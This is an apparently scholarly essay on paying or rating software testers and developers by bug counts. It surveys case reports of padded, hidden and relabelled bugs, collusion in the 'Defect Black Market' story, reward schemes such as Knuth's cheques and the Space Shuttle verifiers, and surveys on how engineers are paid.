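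A reporter spoke to several dozen current and former video-game testers, many of them anonymously, for a feature on the games site Kotaku that TechSpot republished. At some companies, managers set strict bug quotas and threatened to shorten the contracts of testers who missed them, and testers competed to find the biggest bugs first. One tester said some colleagues held back a major bug until Friday afternoon, hoping to create weekend overtime. This exploited hourly pay and would have worked without a quota. The feature is the broadest testimony about quotas here, but the reporter does not say how many companies had them or how often testers padded their reports.

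Dorans says testers under quotas "snipe each other" for genuine bugs and stop working together because they cannot share the credit. Managers can step in to stop the gaming, but that causes resentment and takes time away from testing. He also objects to schemes that give more points for serious bugs. If the game crashes on the route every player takes, the points go to whoever types the report fastest, and a colleague who finally works out how to reproduce a rare crash gets no more points than that.

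A quota can also limit how many bugs a tester reports. The Microsoft blog post *Assessing Tester Performance*, which drew comments in April and May 2009, gives a hypothetical example. Faced with a weekly target, its author would report two or three bugs more than expected and save the rest in case the next week was a poor one. The tester would look steady and slightly above average, while developers waited for reports of bugs she had already found.

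All of these schemes reward testers for working on the buggiest parts of a program. Guin notes that a tester on a new feature may find more bugs than one on an old feature, and that someone who spends the year writing tools will have little time to find any. In Kaner's second project, checking the graphic filters was important work that produced about one bug a week, so a tester paid by the count would have had a reason to avoid it. Dorans adds that quotas tend not to fall as a game nears release, when the program should contain fewer bugs. Testers then have to pad their reports or miss the target, even if everyone has done good work.

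Some companies and consultants still use or recommend these schemes. *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem*, a 2025 post on Scrum.org, presents a "real world example" in which a company tied individual bonuses to the number of high-priority bugs, and people responded by manipulating the priorities. Sharovatov found articles in 2026 that recommended targets for each tester, including three to seven defects fixed per day. He points out that developers fix defects, so this target measures their work rather than the testers'. His examples don't show how many companies follow the advice.

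### What the critics would use instead

When clients told Kaner that they had to measure testers somehow, he suggested a random number generator, which he thought would be fairer than a bug count and might be more accurate. His serious answer was to look closely at the work. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Software Testers*, a talk he gave in 2002 and revised in 2006, advises managers to visit each tester every week, ask to see her best work and most interesting bugs, and ask why she chose her tests. It also advises them to read some of her reports as they come in, because bugs are harder to reproduce once they are fixed. Kaner wanted managers to ask programmers, technical support staff and documentation writers specific questions, such as what they had needed from the tester and what was left for them to do. He also wanted the criteria to depend on the job, so a tester who builds tools would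 not be judged by her bug reports.

This approach would have recognised the value of the showstopper hunter. Kaner also argues that people are less likely to manipulate an evaluation they consider fair, but he warns that ratings by colleagues or programmers can turn into popularity contests. He recommends the approach for coaching and layoff decisions but not for setting the size of a raise, so a manager who wanted bug counts to divide a bonus pool would still need another method.

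The evidence for Kaner's approach is thin. Kaner and Bond wrote in 2004 that line managers appeared to have used their detailed examples effectively, but they had no trial to cite. *Performance Appraisal of Software Testers* (Kanij, Grundy and Merkel, 2014) calls the method plausible but "not supported by any research results", and adds that it takes a lot of time and depends on the reviewer's perceptions. Testers seem to share Kaner's priorities. In *Performance Assessment Metrics for Software Testers* (2012), Kanij and colleagues reported a survey with 104 responses, in which the number of bugs found was rated less important than any of the four other factors and the quality of bug reports was among the highest rated. The survey is evidence of what testers think is fair, but it does not show that managers who follow their advice get better software.

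James Whittaker, who advised test managers at Microsoft, wanted them to stop using bug leader boards, or at least to stop basing bonuses on them. In *measuring testers*, he tells them to measure how much a tester has improved the developers. He argues that removing a bug improves the program once, whereas helping a developer understand the mistake prevents others like it. He cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that the real value of tests is in exposing weaknesses in the methods and skill of the people who write the code. He gives no data and no way to measure the improvement. A tester could game the obvious measure, a fall in the number of bugs reported in the developers' code, by reporting fewer of them.

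Osterman's colleagues were more willing to keep the count. Over lunch they agreed that it was interesting but could not be the only metric. One of them, Alan Ludwig, argued that a manager must measure the work and then judge, every time, what the number is worth. Four security holes found in two weeks, for example, might be worth more than 20 trivial bugs. Ludwig also warned against relying on severity ratings for this, because testers often set the ratings themselves. This compromise keeps some of the information in the count, but Austin's objection still applies because testers who know that the number affects their review have a reason to raise it.

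Kanij and colleagues turned a similar compromise into an appraisal form. Their first version averaged seven scores. Two of these came from bug counts, one adjusted for how hard the bugs were to find and the other for their severity. They planned to compare the form's results with managers' own ratings of the same testers, but too few managers took part, so they asked for comments on the form instead. Fourteen managers responded, and most thought the form was at least somewhat appropriate.

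The same project asked 18 managers about appraisal in general. When they suggested criteria of their own, four mentioned bugs found after delivery, two the number of bugs found, and one the severity of those bugs. Kanij and colleagues were "slightly puzzled" that the number of bugs came up more often than their severity. They could not tell whether these managers were unaware of the objections to bug counts or had found the problems milder in practice than Kaner suggested.

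## Case reports of hidden and relabelled bugs

Testers pad their reports when a high count makes them look good, but when managers want a low count, people can leave a bug unrecorded, record it late, or label it as something that isn't counted. The fullest account of how bugs are hidden in these ways is in Hoffman's *The Darker Side of Metrics* (2000). Hoffman, a consultant, had worked in software for over 25 years and had set up several measurement programmes. He writes that every software organisation he had watched use metrics for more than a few years developed "bizarre behaviors" as a result.

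His cases come from real companies, but he changed details to disguise them and sometimes merged several organisations into one example. He does not say how many companies he saw or how common each practice was. Most of his examples concern targets for releasing a product, where nobody's pay depended on their own bug count. They suggest that people hide bugs even without a bonus, but provide little evidence of how many more they would hide to earn one.

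### Improving a ratio without fixing anything

Some of these companies judged whether a product was ready by dividing the number of bugs found by the number fixed. A ratio above 1 means the backlog of known bugs is growing, and a ratio below 1 means it is shrinking. If testers find 60 bugs in a week and developers fix 50, the ratio is 1.2. If the testers leave 20 of those bugs unreported, it drops to 0.8. It also drops to 0.8 if they report all 60 and someone closes another 25 reports without changing the program, as long as the database counts every closed report as fixed.

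Hoffman saw testers at one company withhold reports to befriend developers who were under pressure to reduce the number of open bugs. Tirole expected colleagues to trade favours of this kind in place of cash. Hoffman also saw testers elsewhere wait to record a bug until the developer had a fix ready, which made repairs look quick. Some developers reported their own bugs only after fixing them, so their reports never added to the backlog.

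Relabelling bugs lowers the count while leaving the reports in the database. In one case, somebody closed 25 reports as duplicates of a single new one. The 25 had only the subsystem in common, and the new report referred readers back to them for a description of the problem. The number of open reports fell by 24, but no bugs had been fixed. Another organisation counted bugs only after screening them and assigning them to someone. A dozen bugs there had gone unresolved for more than four weeks, so staff assigned them to a developer called "Unassigned", which removed them from the count.

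### Pocket lists

Developers and testers also kept what Hoffman calls "pocket lists", private lists of bugs they knew about but had not reported. A developer who reported a bug in her own code made the code look bad and then had to deal with the bug. Some lists were fairly harmless, covering bugs that a developer noticed and fixed without telling anyone, but others contained bugs she knew colleagues were likely to run into.

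One manager publicly criticised people who had more than five bugs against their modules, the separate parts of a program. After that, the project, which had 40 modules, never had more than 200 reported bugs and seldom had fewer.

The total of 200 is the more suspicious part of that result. A manager's anger might conceivably frighten people into writing cleaner code, but then some modules should have had only one or two bugs, and the total should have varied below 200. If no module exceeds five, the total can reach 200 only when all 40 have exactly five, which is very unlikely to happen by itself because modules differ in size and difficulty. It is what one would expect if developers reported bugs up to the limit, withheld the rest, and reported another whenever they fixed one. Hoffman gives no week-by-week figures that would confirm this.

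If an employer starts paying for bugs, staff can also profit from ones they have hidden for months. Hoffman remarks that a "bug bonus" for finding or fixing bugs would encourage people to empty their pocket lists just before release and look heroic.

In another group of cases, managers used a mathematical model to predict how many bugs testers would find. These predictions did affect pay, because managers lowered the ratings and pay of testers who found too few bugs too slowly. Finding too many was also a problem, since managers took it to mean that the product was poor. Testers responded by withholding reports in some weeks and filing trivial ones in others. Someone once defended such a model to Hoffman by saying that an 18-month project had reported exactly the predicted number of bugs every week. Hoffman replies that no real process is that regular. Austin's gremlins could spoil a forecast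 like Simmons's at Intel in the same way.

### How each new rule moved the hiding place

Managers did notice some of this and changed the rules. Hoffman describes one sequence in which each change led to another way around it.

| The rule in force | What people did with unfixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Teams may postpone bugs freely | They deferred bugs to a later release |
| Someone must justify every deferral in person | They merged reports, closing 25 as duplicates of one |
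| Managers review every duplicate | They closed reports in bulk as "no fix intended" |
| Managers review every change of classification | They left reports in a queue for bugs awaiting assignment, outside the statistics, until a resolution was ready |

Each of these rules made one label harder to use, but none gave developers more time to fix bugs or reduced the pressure for a low count, so people moved to the easiest label left. Defending 25 deferrals in person takes 25 explanations, while merging the reports takes one new report and no explanation. Once managers began to check duplicates, "no fix intended" became the easy choice. The last move escaped review because the reports were left waiting and nobody had reclassified them.

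Management could have closed that gap too by counting the queue. The pocket lists would still have remained, because a rule about the database doesn't cover bugs that nobody has entered in it.

The rules also made the records less truthful. When a report is marked as deferred, readers know that the bug is real and that someone may fix it later. When it is falsely marked as a duplicate, they can't easily tell what the bug is, and when it is parked in a queue, they may assume that nobody has looked at it yet. Managers had disliked the original list of postponed bugs, but it was honest, and they could not trust the shorter list that replaced it.

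Some of the bulk closures may have been reasonable, since teams often decide that a minor bug is not worth fixing. They look like evasion because of the order of events, and that order is only as reliable as Hoffman's disguised account. He also mentions places that banned deferring bugs, because a new project that began with old bugs would have poor statistics from the start. These places also could not release a product with known bugs, so developers closed the bugs as "not a defect" or "no fix". The bugs came back in the next project if someone remembered to enter them again.

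### Tests that expect the wrong answer

A team can also hide a known bug by changing a test to expect it. Some companies Hoffman observed tracked the percentage of tests that ran and the percentage that passed. At one, the developers had decided not to fix certain bugs and wanted the testers to drop the tests that kept failing because of them. Management would not allow the number of tests to fall. The two sides compromised by keeping the tests and replacing the expected results with the wrong ones the program produced.

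In the earlier example of a function that should return the larger of 3 and 7, changing the test's expected output from 7 to 3 would let the faulty version pass. The test would then fail if anyone repaired the function, so whoever fixed it would seem to have broken something. Hoffman comments that this keeps the bug in the product forever.

Teams also changed what they counted as a test. If a fault blocks one of ten 1,000-line tests, 10 per cent of the tests cannot run. If the team splits the same 10,000 lines into 200 tests of 50 lines, the fault may block only three of them, or 1.5 per cent. In Hoffman's most extreme example, top managers approved a release because all four tests that could run had passed, although the code was too incomplete to run the other 5,768.

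### Giving bugs to colleagues

A programmer whose manager looks at personal bug totals can improve his own by making a colleague's worse. *If you measure something, people will change their behavior* (2010), a Microsoft blog post by the Windows developer Raymond Chen, describes how a friend discovered this on an earlier job. An automatic process counted everyone's open bugs at four each morning, and managers used the totals to judge the state of the project. Late one night the friend fixed a few bugs and ran the query again to enjoy seeing the number go down, but found that it had gone up.

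Another programmer who was also working late would check the bug count next to his name before going home. If it was too high, he would reassign some of his bugs to other people with a comment such as "I think this is a problem with the XYZ module". This worked best with colleagues who already had long lists, because they might not notice one more bug. Managers could even have praised him for keeping up with his work.

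Chen's story is second-hand, told many years after the event, and about only one programmer, but it shows why such behaviour is hard to prove. Developers often pass on a bug in good faith, as Willie did with Jill's, so a change of owner is not proof by itself. A developer's bug count can matter a good deal even when no bonus depends on it. *Microspeak* (2011), another of Chen's posts, explains the Microsoft slang "bug jail". Some teams set a maximum number of bugs per developer, and anyone above it had to stop all work on new features.

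Whole teams have used priority labels in a similar way. *Whack the Mole*, a guide for software teams that use Scrum, describes a client with 2,000 bugs in the most urgent category. The client wanted to cut that number by 60 per cent, and its reward system backed the target. According to the guide, the teams met the target by moving about 1,200 bugs to the second category. The bonus scheme in *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem* had the same weakness, since it counted only high-priority bugs. Both tricks leave every bug in the database, so a manager who added up all the categories, or everyone's personal totals, would have found as many bugs as before.

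### Developers who pay for their bugs

First-hand accounts from people whose own money was at stake are harder to find. One of the most detailed is by Augusto Evangelisti, a former test lead, in Java Code Geeks' *Ultimate Guide to Reducing the Amount of Defects and other Waste*. His employer calculated a "Defect Detection Index" for the test team:

index = 100 × (bugs found in testing) / (all bugs found, including those found after release)

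If the index fell below 90, nobody on the test team got a bonus. The company judged each developer by the number of bugs testers found in his code, and each business analyst by the number they found in her requirements, the written description of what the program should do.

Every report therefore counted against somebody, and meetings meant to decide which bugs to fix became fights over whom to blame. Development managers argued that any bug was really a missed requirement. Product managers argued that it was a coding error or that the tester had misunderstood. Evangelisti says people shouted at him for letting his testers look beyond the written requirements. The testers protected their index by filing trivial reports, which could take up 30 per cent of their time. Evangelisti, who had a bonus at stake, sat through the same kind of quarrel that Osterman illustrated with his file-ownership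 dispute. He does not name the company or say how many labels changed because of the arguments.

Some teams have charged developers directly for mistakes. In *Is it good or bad practice to make developers pay money*, Martinez (2018) asked other programmers about a list of "taxes" that one team had agreed on. A spelling mistake cost 500 Colombian pesos, then about 15 US cents. Code that would not compile cost 1,000, as did a form field that didn't check what the user typed. The technical lead paid 2,000 for his own mistakes. The money was for beer in December. The lead had suggested the scheme because testers kept reporting the same mistake on different screens.

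Martinez thought the fines caused more problems than they solved, because the team put its effort into arguing with the testers over each bug and less into fixing it. Fines this small were hardly worth arguing over, so the developers were probably defending their reputations as much as their money. This suggests that counting bugs can lead to disputes over how they are labelled even when almost no money is at stake.

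Among the replies, Sandip Das wrote that about five years earlier an employer had deducted his entire salary for a month because of bugs, and that he left the job. He recalled that such penalties made developers write less code and attempt less. He did not mention hiding any bugs. A developer who avoids risky work lowers his bug count without falsifying it, but he also produces less software.

Robin Kretzschmar described a gentler scheme in which his team earned a dinner or another outing if it had no more than six bugs per developer in a cycle, with no penalty if it missed the target. He said communication had improved. Bugs caused by unclear specifications did not count, which gave developers a reason to argue that their bugs belonged in that category, but he reported no such arguments. Several others in the discussion had never heard of fining developers for bugs.

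### The old rule about inspection data

Software engineering's long-standing rule against using bug counts to pay or rank people comes from code inspection, a formal meeting in which colleagues read a program to find errors before anyone tests it. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the method in 1976, based on Fagan's experience at IBM. A team of about four goes through the code with a trained moderator, who records the type and severity of each error. The programmer learns within days which mistakes he tends to make. Fagan wrote that the results were for the programmer's benefit and that managers should "not under any circumstances" use them in performance appraisals.

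Fagan's method of estimating how many errors remain in a module depends on inspectors recording every error they find. He explains that if inspections usually catch half the errors and one inspection finds ten, about ten more probably remain. Suppose the inspectors record only four of the ten and tell the programmer about the other six privately. A manager who uses Fagan's calculation will then expect four more errors when about ten probably remain, and may decide that the module needs no further inspection.

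Sceptics told Fagan that managers were bound to use inspection results against programmers. He answered that in three years, with hundreds of programmers and tens of managers, he had found no case of this. But Fagan was promoting his own method, and he might not have heard about a manager who quietly took the numbers into account. His sample summary form is addressed to two managers and gives the programmer's name beside the module, so the rule against using the results this way relied on the managers' restraint.

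About 25 years later, Wiegers reported a case in *A Little Help from Your Friends* in which that restraint failed. A company had run successful inspections for two years when its development manager announced that finding more than five bugs in an inspection would count against the author. The quality manager who told Wiegers about it said the developers were very nervous.

The manager had just made the announcement, so Wiegers could only predict how people would respond. He thought developers might avoid submitting their work for inspection, refuse to inspect a friend's work, or hold unofficial reviews beforehand to filter out the bugs. Inspectors might argue over whether something was a defect or a question, because questions did not count. Authors might also submit their work in small pieces. A module with 12 bugs would exceed the limit in one inspection, but if it were split across three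 inspections that found four bugs each, it would not count against its author.

*Juking the Stats* (2015), a blog post about a proposed "bug injection rate", similarly predicts that developers would rename bugs as change requests and fix small ones outside the official system. The writer's own team set aside time for everyone to try to break the software, and the post points out that a team judged by its bug rate would do better to stop doing this.

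Wiegers wrote that he would refuse to take part in inspections if management insisted on using the counts for appraisals. He preferred that a coordinator combine the results of several inspections so that nobody could link them to an author. He also heard from a fellow consultant about a quality engineer who had shown his team summaries of the bugs found in reviews, without naming authors or their work. Reviewers soon found fewer bugs, and the consultant, who knew the team, concluded that the authors had learned what to look for and were writing better code. The count would also have fallen if reviewers had hidden bugs, but they had less reason to do so when the summaries named no one.

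## Case reports of collusion, and of rewards and rivalry that held up

Most of the people in Hoffman's cases were trying to keep a bug count down. An employer who pays both testers and developers for every bug gives them a reason to work together to push it up. The best-known account of this collusion is *The Defect Black Market* (2008), which Alex Papadimoulis wrote for a humour column in Visual Studio Magazine about software projects gone wrong.

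### The Defect Black Market

The chief technology officer of a midsize warehousing and transport company in Northern California wanted better logistics software, and promised $10 to the tester who found a bug and $10 to the programmer who fixed it.

On the first day, an ordinary day's work earned each tester and developer $30 to $40 extra. On the second, testers double-checked every test, developers worked through lunch, and the average bonus rose to $50. By the fourth day, testers who repeatedly ran the same tests found only a few problems, and developers kept reloading the list of unassigned bugs in case one appeared. Then almost every developer went out to lunch with a tester. That afternoon the developers wrote new features and tidied old code, the testers quickly found small, obscure faults in the code, and the developers quickly fixed them. The average bonus that day was $120, for 12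 bugs each.

A developer named Damon held out until the sixth day, when a tester came to his cubicle and proposed that he change an "And" to an "Or" in the code that checked senders' addresses. Eight test cases would then fail, and because each failure counted as a bug, the two would earn $80 each. Using an unchecked address where the program needed the checked one would cause six more failures and bring the total to $140 each. Damon agreed, then hesitated and walked around the office, where he heard that the officer was about to end the bonuses. Papadimoulis writes that the market lasted five days, which seems inconsistent with a meeting on the sixth.

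The tester's plan combined planting bugs with defect splitting. One wrong word would have cost the company $160, because it paid per failed test rather than per fault. Paying per fault would have cut that to $20, still a good return for changing a word and changing it back. The tester also supplied the test scripts, so Damon would have known in advance which mistakes paid the most.

Nobody has verified the story. Papadimoulis names neither the company nor anyone in it except Damon, and the column offered readers $100 and a T-shirt for each tale it printed. When the story appeared on The Daily WTF, the humour site that Papadimoulis runs, one reader had been hearing versions of it for at least 20 years and wondered whether it had ever happened. Another had heard it from several people, who each claimed it had happened to them. Folklore spreads through this kind of retelling, but many companies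 may also have had the same bad idea.

Many readers recognised the plot from a Dilbert comic strip of the mid-1990s, in which a manager announces a $10 bonus for each bug and an employee named Wally declares that he is going to write himself a minivan. The line soon became shorthand for the problem. On a mailing list for users of IBM computers, blair (1998) quoted it in reply to someone who had described a former client, a consulting firm. The firm had begun to consider documented and fixed bugs when setting year-end bonuses, and the following year the number rose about tenfold. Staff may have planted bugs, but they may also have started to record mistakes that they used to correct without telling anyone.

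A few readers of The Daily WTF thought the officer's scheme had worked, since it cleared the existing bugs in about three days for a modest sum. One suggested that the company should have planned to stop there. It could also have paid only for bugs in code written before the announcement, so that nobody could earn money by planting new ones. Another reader wanted the bonus to apply whenever more than 50 issues were outstanding. Someone replied that staff would then do nothing for months until there were enough bugs to trigger it, much as Hoffman expected people to save up their pocket lists for a bug bonus.

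### A developer who paid his testers

The Windows developer Raymond Chen once tried paying testers for bugs himself, more than ten years before he described the experiment in Microsoft's *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009). Whenever he fixed a bug in his own code, he paid the tester who had found it, and he paid more for good bugs than for what he calls "weenie" ones. He thinks he made a few dozen payments.

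The payments went from one partner to the other, so r + d in the earlier arithmetic was zero and the pair had nothing to gain by planting a bug. If Chen had agreed to a tester's suggestion to plant one, he would have done extra work and paid the tester out of his own money.

Chen could still have saved money by resolving a real bug as "invalid" or "won't fix", but he points out that the tester saw every resolution and could reopen a report that Chen had closed on a false pretext. The tester knew the bug best and would lose money if it was falsely labeled. Damon's company had no such protection. Only the company was harmed by a planted bug, and its managers saw a record of bugs found and promptly fixed, which was what they had asked for.

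Reopening a report does not force anyone to fix it, so the check also relied on Chen's good faith. He writes that he likes to think he decided each case on its technical merits. He probably did, but a developer who volunteers to pay for his own mistakes is unlikely to cheat, so his case may not show how others would behave. He also designed the scheme, funded it and wrote the only account of it. He does not say whether testers found more or better bugs than before.

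A compulsory version might go differently. One reader of The Daily WTF proposed that programmers pay testers $10 for each bug, and that testers pay the company $100 for each bug that reached customers. A reader called fred replied that nobody would agree to work on difficult code and the testers would never approve a release, adding "Been here, done that."

Another reader, Jobbo, recalled a scheme that "actually worked". A project had a pot of money, perhaps $20,000. Testers earned a premium from it for each defect they found, and the developers received whatever was left at the end. This resembles Chen's transfer, but between two groups. If the premium is $10 and ten developers share the remainder equally, a planted bug earns the tester $10 and costs each developer $1. The tester and the developer who planted it are together $9 ahead, less the value of their time. The other developers have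 a reason to watch for such deals, which nobody at Damon's company had. Jobbo gives no bug counts and does not explain how anyone judged the scheme a success.

### The Black Team at IBM

Other reported successes involved no payment per bug. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister devoted a chapter of *Peopleware*, their book about managing software teams, to a group of testers known as the Black Team. According to The Mary Sue's *IBM's Nefarious "Black Team"*, IBM managers in the 1960s noticed that some employees were better at finding bugs and put them in one group, whose performance then improved greatly. Its members moved on from testing programs to trying anything that might break them, and other employees came to fear the group.

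These testers gained a reputation, but it is harder to say how much they improved. IBM chose people who already stood out, so the group would have beaten an average team even if working together had added nothing. Only a comparison with the members' own earlier results could separate the effect of working together from the effect of selection.

The details are also shaky. The Japan Times' *all it takes is a bit of inspired teamwork* (2002) calls the story "something of a legend", and The Mary Sue warns that some of it is internet lore. Solipsys' *The Black Team* repeats an anecdote about one member that its writer heard "13th hand". The story makes it plausible that testers will work hard for a reputation as the people who can break anything, but it cannot show how many more bugs they find as a result.

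### Coders and verifiers on the Space Shuttle

Rivalry between testers and developers has a much better record on the Space Shuttle's flight software. *Computers in Spaceflight*, NASA's history of its onboard computers, describes how IBM, which wrote the software, put its testers, called "verifiers", under a separate manager, with no ties to the development group. IBM had slightly fewer than half as many verifiers as developers, and the verifiers used 35 per cent of the software budget. They treated every program they received as untested, and could try to prove that the written requirements were wrong.

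Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, found the rivalry still strong after the group had moved to Lockheed Martin. The group's senior technical manager, Ted Keller, told him that the two sides competed to find errors and sometimes fought "like cats and dogs". Developers had started formally inspecting their own code, hoping to leave the verifiers nothing to find. The verifiers complained that this cut into their testing time, and they wanted credit for some errors found before their tests began.

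Both sides had their standing at stake, since the developers succeeded if the verifiers found no errors and the verifiers succeeded by finding as many as they could. Fishman mentions no bonus for either. A database recorded who had found each error and how it had slipped past earlier checks, but a staff member told him that nobody was punished for making one. Because several people had reviewed every piece of code, the group shared responsibility for errors and looked for the weakness in its procedures.

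The Shuttle group used the same kind of statistical model as Hoffman's companies to predict how many errors each version should contain. Hoffman's testers lost pay when they found too few bugs, so they adjusted their reports to match the forecast. When the Shuttle group found too few, everyone went back over the work until the results matched the prediction. They could also have been tempted to record a few doubtful errors to finish sooner, but they had no money to gain by it.

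Fishman reports that the group found 85 per cent of its errors before formal testing and 99.9 per cent before delivery to NASA. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, and he says a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), by an expert committee of the National Research Council, gives lower figures of about 80 per cent before IBM built each new version and 98 per cent before its first release. Out of 1,000 errors, 98 per cent leaves 20 and 99.9 per cent leaves one. The group may have improved in the three years between the two accounts, or counted from a different point.

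The committee's percentages came from IBM's own measures. Such percentages also cover only the errors found so far, so each late discovery lowers them. They resemble the Defect Detection Index that determined bonuses at Evangelisti's company, where testers kept the index from falling by filing trivial reports.

Fishman calls the software "bug-free", but his own figures include some errors. Between 1981 and the National Research Council committee's review, people reported 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of them were in code that flew, though none took effect in flight. Twelve less serious errors did take effect in flight, and three of those threatened the mission. The committee also found that the contractors' inspections paid little attention to unusual conditions such as hardware failures.

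The committee was also concerned about the independence of Intermetrics, a separate company that checked the contractors' work, because the Shuttle programme controlled the company's budget and decided what it could investigate. To save money, the programme had cut short an analysis that might have found the error behind a problem during a rendezvous with a satellite. The people under inspection therefore had some control over the inspector, though without a secret deal of the kind Tirole describes.

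It is hard to say how much the rivalry contributed to the low error rate. One senior manager told Fishman that the verifiers' presence made developers more careful. Pennarun had seen the opposite on his own team, where developers tested their work less once testers became their adversaries. The Shuttle developers took pride in handing over code without errors, so they had a reason to test it first. They also worked on one program for one customer, with $35 million a year, and astronauts' lives depended on their code. For a navigation change of 6,366 lines, they worked from 2,500 pages of specifications. Any of these might explain the low error rate better than the rivalry.

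### Knuth's reward cheques

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded readers for finding errors in his books since the late 1960s. The usual payment is $2.56 because 256 cents make one "hexadecimal dollar", as Knuth explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (programmers often count in sixteens, and 256 is 16 × 16). His generous definition of an error, quoted by Drozd (2019) in *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00*, covers anything "technically, historically, typographically, or politically incorrect". Drozd found three errors and earned three hexadecimal dollars, or $7.68.

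Knuth rewarded the first person to find each bug in TeX, his typesetting program, and periodically doubled the reward from one cent until he capped it at $327.68. Under a flat fee, the pay for an hour's search falls as bugs become scarcer, and a rising fee can offset that. But it also gives anyone who knows of a bug a reason to wait for the next doubling, although someone else may report it first. In 1989, the owner of TrueTeX, a website about his own version of the program, received only $2.56 because the lines he had found were redundant but harmless.

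It is hard to attribute the results to the money. *The Errors of TEX* (Knuth, 1989) logs more than 850 changes made over ten years, but these include changes from Knuth's first debugging of the program in 1978. According to TrueTeX, Knuth said in 2002 that nobody had reported an error in TeX since 1994 or 1995. But his *Recent News* (2008) announced a new version with some bugs fixed, and TUG, the TeX users' group, lists further reports received since the 2021 update.

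Few recipients wanted the money, and by 2008 they had cashed only nine of the first 275 cheques that Knuth sent out from the beginning of 2006. TrueTeX's owner, who had never met anyone who cashed one, locked his own away and hung a colour copy on his office wall. Pride in the cheques caused the scheme's one serious failure. Recipients showed them off, criminals copied the printed account numbers, and Knuth had to close three bank accounts. He did not suspect any of the recipients. In 2008 he replaced the cheques with certificates from an imaginary bank, though Drozd writes that Knuth will still send real money to anyone who asks.

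Readers who claim Knuth's cheques cannot plant mistakes in his books, and most people who claim public bug bounties are outsiders in the same way. Knuth could plant a mistake, but he would be paying the reward himself. He also decides what counts. Volunteers screen reports about TeX before he sees them, and he does not have to call something a bug just because the report was accepted. An employer with that power might save money by rejecting good reports, but Knuth would lose more in reputation than he saved on rewards.

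The cheques may still have steered readers towards the easier errors. In 2008 Knuth complained that hundreds of people had sent corrections to his drafts, but nobody had commented on several of the exercises that had taken him the most work. He doubted that he had got them all right and suspected that readers were avoiding the hard material. He asked people to write in if they had checked one of these exercises and found nothing wrong. A reward for errors pays nothing for such confirmation, though it can be useful, as when Kaner's senior tester spent five weeks confirming that the graphic filters were sound.

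### Who loses when someone finds a bug

The cases differ in what happened to the person who could create a fault once somebody else found it.

| Case | Who could create a fault | What it meant for them when someone found it | What the finder gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect Black Market | The developers | A gain of $10 | $10 |
| Chen's payments | Chen | A payment out of his own pocket | The same payment |
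| Black Team | IBM's programmers | Probably embarrassment | Reputation |
| Space Shuttle | The developers | A point lost to the verifiers | Standing |
| Knuth's rewards | Knuth | Usually $2.56 | A cheque that few people cashed |

One hypothesis is that people plant bugs when someone who can create a fault gains from its discovery, and that rewards for finding faults are safer when that person loses instead. This would explain why Damon's colleagues colluded and why nobody reports planted bugs in the other four cases. Such rewards do not necessarily prevent disputes, though. The Shuttle's coders and verifiers argued over credit, and Evangelisti's colleagues, whose bugs counted against them, fought over labels.

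The size and kind of the reward could also explain the pattern. Damon's colleagues could make $120 a day in cash, while the other finders worked for small sums or for honour. The people differed too, since Chen and Knuth chose to pay for their own mistakes and lives depended on the Shuttle group's work. Successful schemes may also sound better than they were, because the people who describe them often designed them or took part in them.

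A scheme that forced developers to pay testers large sums against their will would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the hypothesis is right, the developers would dispute labels and avoid risky code but would not plant bugs. The reader called fred, who claimed to have seen a scheme like this, complained that programmers refused difficult work and testers would not approve a release, but did not mention planted bugs.

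## Surveys and controlled experiments on paying for bugs

A survey can help to establish how common bug-count incentives are, which case reports cannot show because people tend to write about schemes that went badly wrong or unusually well. Case reports also cannot separate the effect of a scheme from the character of the people who chose it, which was the difficulty with Chen and Knuth. An experiment can do so if the researcher assigns people to schemes at random. Researchers have done a little of both, though much of their work concerns appraisals, priority labels and goals rather than money.

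### What employers pay for and what engineers want

Bershadskyy, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, surveyed people in the industry before designing an experiment on pay. They got 30 usable responses from their own contacts, social media and employees of one company. Respondents ticked the parts of pay their employer used and the parts they would prefer. Engineers had to state their preferences as if they led the team or the organisation.

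| Part of pay | Employer uses it | Respondent prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage for time worked | 24 | 16 |
| Bonus tied to the company's results | 12 | 16 |
| Bonus for the quality of one's own work, such as one per bug found | 0 | 12 |
| Bonus for working fast | 0 | 9 |
| Bonus for completing a task, such as finding all the bugs | 0 | 3 |
| Penalty for poor work, such as missed bugs | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 30 people surveyed received only a fixed wage. Twelve wanted a bonus for the quality of their own work, and none reported receiving one. That zero may not be exact, because Bershadskyy and colleagues also mention fixed wages combined with a bonus for personal performance, without giving a number.

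Nobody wanted penalties. An employer who followed these preferences by paying both testers and developers per bug would recreate the conditions of the Defect Black Market.

The survey provides little evidence about testers, because only two of the 30 respondents were testers. Twenty respondents worked in Germany, and the answers may not resemble those of video-game testers on short contracts. Even in a random sample, zero out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

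Kanij and colleagues' two surveys covered testers and their managers, but asked about appraisal, not pay. Several managers in the 2014 survey suggested judging testers by escaped bugs. The 2012 survey invited its respondents, most of them testers, to add their own criteria, and only one suggested escaped bugs. This surprised Kanij and colleagues, since escaped bugs seem closer to the result that matters. The testers were not asked why. They may have had Bolton's objection in mind, that much of what escapes is outside their control, or they may have disliked a measure that can only count against them.

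Four of the 18 managers suggested counting how many test cases a tester runs in a given time. Hoffman had seen a team turn ten long tests into 200 short ones, so this number is at least as easy to inflate as a bug count.

The 2014 survey is a less useful guide to what companies do because its figures are inconsistent. It reports that 78 per cent of organisations had a special appraisal method for testers, which would leave four of the 18 without one. It also reports that 14 per cent of those without one did not appraise testers at all, but 14 per cent of four is less than one. One manager said that the organisation judged testers by bugs found in live use. None of these surveys shows what proportion of testers have pay that depends on a bug count.

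### Exaggerated priorities

Testers who get credit only for fixed bugs have a reason to exaggerate their bugs' urgency, because developers usually fix urgent ones first. *The Assessor's Dilemma* (Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues, 2020) calls this "priority inflation". The researchers surveyed a convenience sample of 152 software engineers. According to the project's priority inflation site, about 25 per cent worked on projects where people frequently overstated priorities, and another 64 per cent said it happened occasionally.

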